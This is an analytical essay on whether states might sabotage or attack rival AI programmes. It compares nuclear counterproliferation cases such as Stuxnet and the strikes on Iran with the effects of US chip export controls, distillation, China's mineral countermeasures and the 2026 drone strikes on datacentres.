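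Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet suggested the opposite of three common beliefs about cyberattacks: that they help weak states against strong ones, that attacking is easier than defending, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. Stuxnet's presumed makers were powerful states attacking a weaker one. They needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant, and even then they couldn't be sure what their software would do. They also chose software partly to avoid an open war, which is why Lindsay thinks cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working.

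If Lindsay is right about deterrence, two nuclear powers such as the United States and China are more likely to sabotage each other's AI programmes than to bomb them. Failures are common in large training runs, so the victim might blame its own engineers for a while, as Iran's operators presumably did. Cyberattacks may not stay as difficult as Lindsay describes, because an AI very good at finding software flaws could do some of the work that made Stuxnet so demanding. But a particular method usually stops working once the victim discovers it, so states may not be able to sabotage a rival's project whenever they need to, as MAIM requires.

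In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay treated Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns. Assassins killed four scientists linked to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led its earlier weapons research, in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. The law had other causes, above all the American withdrawal in 2018 from a deal limiting Iran's programme. But the killings did not stop Iran, which by April 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent usually wanted for weapons.

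### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and other targets. During the twelve-day campaign it also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, the three most important nuclear sites. President Trump said the enrichment plants were "obliterated".

According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating. Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Analysts disagreed about how long Iran would take to recover. A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency seemed to undercut Trump's claim (Nextgov, *Annual intelligence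 assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections*, 2026).

The official American account was still inconsistent in March 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote in a statement for the Senate that the strikes had obliterated the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. She added that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were "buried and shuttered with cement" (Hall and Schneid, 2026). But she told the senators in person that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage and still intended to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026). Asked why she had left out parts of her written statement, she said she was short of time. Senator Mark Warner accused her of skipping the parts that contradicted the president, who had just gone to war with Iran again.

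The most useful public estimate is how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it chose to. US intelligence put this at three to six months before the strikes of June 2025 and nine to twelve months after them, according to officials cited in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). By that estimate, destroying Iran's main enrichment plants added about six months. The estimate counts from when Iran's leaders decide to build a bomb, and there is no public evidence that they have, so the strikes won't necessarily delay an Iranian bomb by six months. The estimate was still nine to twelve months in May 2026, so either Iran had done little to rebuild or American agencies had failed to detect the rebuilding.

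The second round achieved less. Trump and other officials gave both a preventive and a preemptive reason for the war that began on 28 February 2026: to set back Iran's nuclear programme and to head off an Iranian missile attack (Fortune, 2026). The attacks concentrated on conventional military targets, though Israel also hit important nuclear sites, the Miami Herald reported. After more than two months, US intelligence judged that the attacks had done only "minimal damage" to the nuclear programme, according to Middle East Eye (2026). The most likely reason is that the first round had already destroyed much of what aircraft could reach, leaving uranium that nobody could find and knowledge, which bombs can't destroy. Iran hit targets across the region, including datacentres in the Gulf.

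### What inspectors lost sight of

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Its inspectors had checked all but 8 kilograms of that themselves before the bombing. A year later, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

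Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, agreed in September to procedures for resuming inspections, and cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections would be incompatible with Iran's security while the threats against it continued. By then, satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The inspectors asked to look inside, and Iran refused.

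In November 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors still did not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identifies another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible site for rebuilding.

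An attacker can therefore do great damage and end up knowing less about the threat than before. In June 2025 Israel and the United States could read regular reports on how much uranium Iran had. By late 2026 they had to rely on satellites, spies and Iran's own statements, and inspectors had visited only an undamaged power station in the previous quarter.

Diplomacy has not recovered the uranium. A June 2026 memorandum called for Iran at least to dilute it in return for sanctions relief, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched material. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that most of the fighting had stopped, but that the United States was still blockading Iran's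 ports and Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than they used to. US intelligence agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in one than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Critics of preventive strikes would expect this, but Iran has had a change of leader as well as two bombing campaigns, and outsiders can't separate their effects. Khamenei's interest also doesn't mean he has decided to build a bomb.

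### How much delay attacks buy

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, whose data helped to show when states strike nuclear programmes, also examined what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. Peacetime attacks caused only modest delays to the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding depends mainly on the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, so it is more a careful study of two cases than a statistical pattern.

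Two of the wartime campaigns attacked things that were hard to replace. Germany's nuclear scientists needed heavy water, and their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked its equipment in February 1943, but the plant was working again within months, so the Allies had to attack again. American bombers hit it that November, and saboteurs then sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. Iraqi aircraft bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr several times in the 1980s. The German builders would not return, and Iran had to wait for Russia to finish one of the reactors, which started up in 2011.

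Fuhrmann and Kreps found that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. A government that waits for better evidence will have a stronger legal case, but the programme will be harder to attack successfully.

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that bombing Iran would probably not work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have others that nobody knew about, depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and had the engineers to rebuild. The events of 2025 support their point about hidden sites. So far there is less support for their expectation that Iran could rebuild fairly quickly, since Gabbard reported no reconstruction nine months after the strikes. She may have been wrong, or the threat of further bombing may have deterred Iran from rebuilding.

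In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer offers the plausible hypothesis that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may find it too expensive to begin again. An attack on a state partway to a complete nuclear industry could slow the programme or speed it up, because it raises the cost of a bomb but gives the state a new reason to want one. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has powerful people with a stake in doing so, so an attack may speed it up. Syria fits the hypothesis well. Iraq and Iran fit it less well, since Iraq had only a modest programme in 1981 and still responded by pursuing a bomb, while Iran had mastered enrichment and has not yet been seen to race for one.

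In the earlier condition for preventive attack, s is the chance that an attack stops the power shift. If that means stopping it permanently, al-Kibar is the only success among Osirak, al-Kibar, Stuxnet and the strikes of June 2025. Four such different cases aren't enough to estimate s, but they make it unwise to assume that s is high, even for an attacker with far better forces than its target.

### How an AI programme differs as a target

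| Feature | Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 | Iran in 2025 | An American or Chinese AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sites | One in each country | Several, with at least one in an unknown place | Many, owned by several companies |
| Hardest things to replace | A reactor built with foreign help | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Advanced chips and large power supplies |
| What an attack leaves | Some trained scientists | Engineers and probably much of the uranium | Researchers, methods and copies of the models |
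| Owner's ability to retaliate | Weak | Missiles and control over a shipping route | Nuclear weapons |

The last column lacks nearly everything that helped Israel in 1981 and 2007. The United States and China have both mastered the technology, so if the Belfer Center's hypothesis carries over to AI, an attack on either country could make it try harder to advance. Companies run most American AI development for profit and in fairly public view. After an attack, the US government might take over the work, hide it and give it a military purpose, much as Iraq replaced the Osirak reactor, which was under inspection, with a secret weapons programme. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge how close the United States was to AGI.

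Iran may have moved its enriched uranium before the bombs fell, and model files are even harder to eliminate because they can also be copied. To have much chance of stopping a particular model, an attacker would therefore have to strike before training finished, and would need to know when that would be. Killing researchers achieved little in Iran and would probably achieve even less against an AI programme, because thousands of people in several companies and universities understand most of the methods.

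AI is an easier target than a nuclear programme in one respect. A large datacentre needs power and cooling, so it can't operate in a sealed tunnel, where uranium can be stored. Destroying enough datacentres would slow a developer even if it kept all its files and engineers, but destroying enough of them would be difficult. Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan held most of Iran's known enrichment effort, whereas the computing power of the United States is spread over many sites, and a developer that lost one could rent or requisition space in another.

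A six-month delay did little for the security of Israel or the United States, because Iran could still build a bomb afterwards. In a race as close as the one over AI, the same delay could change who wins. This is the best argument that attacking an AI rival is more tempting than the nuclear record suggests. It holds only if the attacker is close behind or just ahead, AGI is as decisive as its believers expect, and the victim does not retaliate in kind.

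The weak retaliation against past attacks is the part of this record that applies least to AI. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and could not spare forces to attack Israel. Syria chose to say little. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, did retaliate, and in 2026 its disruption of shipping raised oil prices around the world. China could do the same and also threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. Silence helped Syria and Israel avoid a war, but the bombing of a datacentre would be hard to keep quiet because its customers would notice at once.

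The part of the nuclear record that applies best to AI may be the dependence on foreign suppliers. Bombs destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in minutes, but Iraq failed to replace it largely because France would no longer help. The countries that produce advanced chips and the machines for making them have some of the same power over Chinese AI developers, and can use it without attacking anyone.

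## What export controls on AI chips have done

The United States has used its hold over chip supply against Chinese AI since October 2022. It restricts sales to Chinese companies of advanced AI chips, and of the memory and machines they would need to make comparable chips themselves. Apart from racing harder, export controls are the only preventive action that a government now openly uses against a rival's AI. The controls have left China short of computing power, but its best models are only months behind the American ones, and China has found effective ways to retaliate.

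### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export certain chips to China. Whether a chip needs one depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The bureau sometimes also considers memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can fetch data, because slow memory can leave a fast processor idle.

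A licence requirement can amount to a ban, depending on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives a very good reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they consider each application on its merits. The government can therefore loosen the controls a great deal without changing the list of chips that need a licence.

The controls on chipmaking tools limit which chips China can produce. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits using light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but the process takes more steps and ruins more chips. The United States also restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors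 need in large amounts. Almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

Many of these goods never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad may need a US licence if its maker used American technology or equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips, depends on American tools and software, so it has to comply. The controls still work much better if foreign governments cooperate. Japan, another big producer of chipmaking equipment, restricted 23 types of it in July 2023, and the Dutch began requiring licences for some of ASML's older machines that September. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 critique of the controls, describes both countries as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the policy.

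Some supporters of the controls think restricting chipmaking equipment matters more than restricting chips. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) that restricting chip sales limits what China can get today, while restricting equipment limits what it can produce for years.

### Four years of rules and reversals

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with powerful processors but slower connections. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much weaker processor but fast memory, so it is poor for training new models but good for running finished ones.

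| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Designed for China, licence required from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Designed for China, sales halted in April 2025 and allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the rule also covered the weights of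 certain advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, as the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

President Trump changed his policy on chips for China several times. His administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On the day of Trump's announcement, a court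 unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million of Nvidia chips, including some H200s (Introl, *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, 2026).

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore use restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One Singapore company, Megaspeed, is suspected of selling such access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

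A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows they will go to a datacentre that provides Chinese-owned companies with a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked datacentres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Datacentres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

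Politics may have influenced the timing of the Commerce Department's rule on remote access to AI chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The argument over export controls has continued since, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

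### What American companies may sell to China now

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current policy on direct sales. Officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Applications for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200, still face a presumption of denial. The four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule don't affect this policy.

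An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. China may receive at most half as many chips of each model as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

A Chinese company can't avoid these conditions by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are, and dates this requirement to November 2023. The January 2026 rule keeps a presumption of denial for subsidiaries outside China, so a Chinese company can get an H200 more easily in Shanghai than in Singapore.

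### Keeping a lead as an official aim

When the controls began, the bureau justified them mainly by the danger that China would use the chips for weapons and surveillance. But in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in some technologies, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

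The Trump administration has written this aim into regulation. The January 2026 rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule's conditions are partly meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Officials also defend selling the H200 as good for American leadership. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in a statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official statement on the November rule, gives a narrower purpose, which is to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions.

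By the US government's own account, the controls are preventive action. The United States restricts chip sales to every Chinese company, including ones that make chatbots, because it wants to limit what China as a whole can do with AI later. If it were worried only about Chinese weapons, it could restrict only sales to the army and its suppliers.

### How much computing power China has

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI systems it identified, and China about 15 per cent. The study covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says that the controls keep China's total well below the American one,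 and reports that China's leading developers have repeatedly named the shortage of computing power as a main obstacle.

Chinese factories can't yet make enough AI chips to replace restricted imports. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) estimates that the new policy would let China buy 900,000 H200-class chips in 2026, twice what its own factories could produce, which implies domestic output of about 450,000. Introl sells datacentre services, and nobody outside China can check that output figure.

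Some of Huawei's output also depended on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei despite the controls. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Huawei's 910C chip uses two, so the company had enough for about a million chips and could appear more self-sufficient than it was until the dies ran out.

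Chinese companies have stockpiled both chips and the machines used to make them. The investment fund behind DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. China's share of revenue at ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought older models while they still could. Announcing or negotiating a restriction in advance gives the target time to stockpile, so the controls took effect more slowly than their dates suggest.

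Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that all the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China would together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is around a million chips. The Information has reported a single set of Nvidia sales to China worth more than $7 billion. If the higher figures are right, evasion has supplied China with more good chips than its own industry has.

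The November rule may reduce the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that it expected Chinese developers to train more of their models in China. Two and a half weeks after the rule, it is too early to tell whether they will find another way around the controls.

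### Distillation

A developer that is short of chips can collect a large number of answers from a stronger model and train its own model to produce similar ones. This method, called distillation, can give the new model skills that would have taken much more computing power to develop from scratch. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. CNAS researchers Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum use the term "adversarial distillation" for distilling American models without permission, which they see as a way for Chinese developers to get around the controls.

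On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

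An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides had an interest in how much of China's progress was attributed to copying. Chinese companies have also published original methods for training models cheaply, which suggests that they did more than copy.

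Like espionage, distillation gives China a reason not to sabotage the American developers it learns from.

### How far chips limit capability

Four years into the controls, Chinese models are still close behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Rhodium Group expected China to match Anthropic's Mythos within months. Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The seven-month gap doesn't measure how much the controls delayed China, because without them the gap might have been smaller or China might have been ahead.

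Training a leading model takes less computing power than many outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some of the most capable models in the world at the time. Kaplan wrote that better methods of designing and training models had contributed most of the recent growth in capability.

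By a rough calculation, the controls can't stop China from training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and in practice a developer might get 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 30,000 H200s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. By the middle estimate, smugglers brought more than four times that many chips into China in 2024 alone. The controls have more effect on rented chips, since a developer using 760 H200s, the most that the November rule allows without a licence, would need about ten years.

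But a developer needs computing power for much more than one training run. Researchers use it to test new methods, most of which fail, and companies use it to serve customers. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a chip shortage may slow the algorithmic progress that reduces the need for chips. A shortage may also limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run, which would matter a great deal if AGI could do the work of researchers or soldiers.

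If a follower learns of each new method as soon as the leader does, its delay depends on how much less computing power it has and how fast methods improve:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power would be about 11 months behind. If efficiency rose twelvefold a year instead, the delay would fall to about eight months, but the gap in capability would stay the same because each month of delay would represent more progress.

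The formula also shows a weakness in the controls. They affect China's computing power, but methods still spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and theft. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stop growing, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The same report says Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large groups of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only most of the models, and that the strongest might have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, chips may still restrict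 who can build the best model.

### China's countermeasures

China has responded mainly by restricting minerals. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, the day after Washington published new limits on memory chips and chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets in cars, robots and missiles, and some foreign factories soon had to stop production. The main cause of the rare earth restrictions was probably the large tariffs Trump had announced two days earlier, though the Cairo Review counts them as retaliation for the chip controls.

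In late September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced rules that closely resembled American policy. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China also planned to review case by case any sales of rare earths for use in advanced chips or in AI with possible military uses. The two presidents agreed to a truce when they met at the end of October. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension.

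The United States thus gave up a control, at least temporarily, to get rare earths. Rhodium Group warns that China could still hold back American production of robots and other devices by restricting raw materials, magnets and batteries. New mines and processing plants outside China would weaken this threat, but they take years to build.

China has also discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Washington does allow. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20 and urged domestic firms to avoid it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said that China was "rejecting" the H200 as well (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Since the H200 would help China catch up faster, rejecting it suggests that China's leaders are willing to accept some delay now so that Washington can't cut them off later.

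### Self-sufficiency

Critics often argue that the controls are speeding up the development of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, writes that they may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a captive market, which subsidies never could. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior local chips. Now they have to, and their money and technical feedback help local chipmakers improve.

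China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for self-sufficiency. Chinese AI chipmakers also can't meet the demand they already have, because they lack good chipmaking tools and memory, so extra demand will not help them much until they can produce more. This is why the limits on tools are so important to the controls' supporters.

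This disagreement explains why people who want the United States to stay ahead are divided over selling the H200 to China. Supporters hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and deprive Huawei of revenue. CNAS researchers Janet Egan and James Sanders think the sales threaten a key American advantage. They have the better argument for the next few years, since Chinese factories can't make nearly enough chips of similar quality. The case for selling is stronger over a decade, but people who expect AGI soon have little reason to plan that far ahead.

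### Whether the controls make an attack less likely

Supporters can argue that controls give the United States more time and make riskier measures unnecessary. A US government confident of its lead has less reason to sabotage Chinese datacentres or threaten to bomb them. This fits Coe's view that sanctions partly substitute for war. The United States has not openly attacked Chinese AI facilities since the controls began, but it probably would not have done so without them either, because China has nuclear weapons and has never been clearly ahead. The absence of open attacks over the past four years is therefore weak evidence that the controls have replaced riskier measures.

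By slowing China, the controls make the United States less likely to lose its lead, which reduces the American motive for a preventive attack. But they also make China more likely to face a rival with a monopoly on AGI. In the earlier condition for preventive attack, this raises r, the chance that the feared power shift is real, for China. The controls may therefore move the motive for attack from the United States to China without reducing the total danger. This effect is probably small while Chinese models are only months behind, and China does not face a deadline like the one the oil embargo set for Japan in 1941. The effect would grow if the controls began to work much better just as AGI seemed near.

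The Cairo Review similarly argues that if governments believe the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, either might consider attacking the other's datacentres, because neither could be sure how close the other was. The article also says the controls block cooperation on AI safety. That view now looks too pessimistic, since Rhodium Group finds that fear of AI-driven cyberattacks is pushing both governments towards common rules for the most capable models. But the same fear has increased American demands for tighter controls, and each new restriction gives China another reason to doubt that the United States will accept any limit on its lead.

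The controls could do the most harm in Taiwan. The Cairo Review suggests that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI using chips from TSMC, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips freely, a war that stopped production would have hurt both the Chinese and American AI industries. Now it would hurt the American industry much more than the Chinese one. A blockade could keep new chips from leaving the island without China having to capture the factories.

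The controls have probably made Taiwan a somewhat more attractive target for China, though less so as TSMC makes more of its advanced chips in Arizona. But a blockade would be a slow way to stop an American project that was close to success, because it would not affect the chips already in American datacentres. It could also lead to war with the United States, and it would cut off the many ordinary chips that Chinese manufacturers still buy from Taiwan. If China captured TSMC's factories, it would struggle to run them without foreign parts, software and engineers. China's claim to Taiwan is also far older than AI, and its leaders would weigh an invasion mainly on other grounds.

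## Attacks on datacentres and AI companies so far

Drones and missiles could destroy the chips in American datacentres, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would leave them untouched. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked datacentres, each during a war that had begun for other reasons. State hackers have targeted AI developers and chip companies for years, nearly always to steal from them.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacentres

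On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Iranian drones hit two datacentres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. A drone also damaged a third Amazon datacentre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* adds that water from fire suppression systems caused further damage.

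Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which certifies datacentres, called them the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

The Free Press Journal reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the datacentres supported US military and intelligence networks. The US military runs software on Amazon's cloud, including a version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected that software. Iran hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain again later in March.

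More than six months after the first strikes, damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). In September Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. By then most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still access.

### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

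In late September 2026 Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian datacentres, and one strike cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed the datacentres supported Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine then struck Russian datacentres, starting with those of Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine and is one of its two leading AI developers. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the first three strikes, and *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes the fourth.

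| Date in October | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | No disruption, according to the bank |

Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also lists a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. Later reports, up to early December, are mostly about repairs.

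ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that people in dozens of Russian cities could not order taxis or use banking services, and that the outages reached Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said "We always respond in kind" and described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian datacentres.

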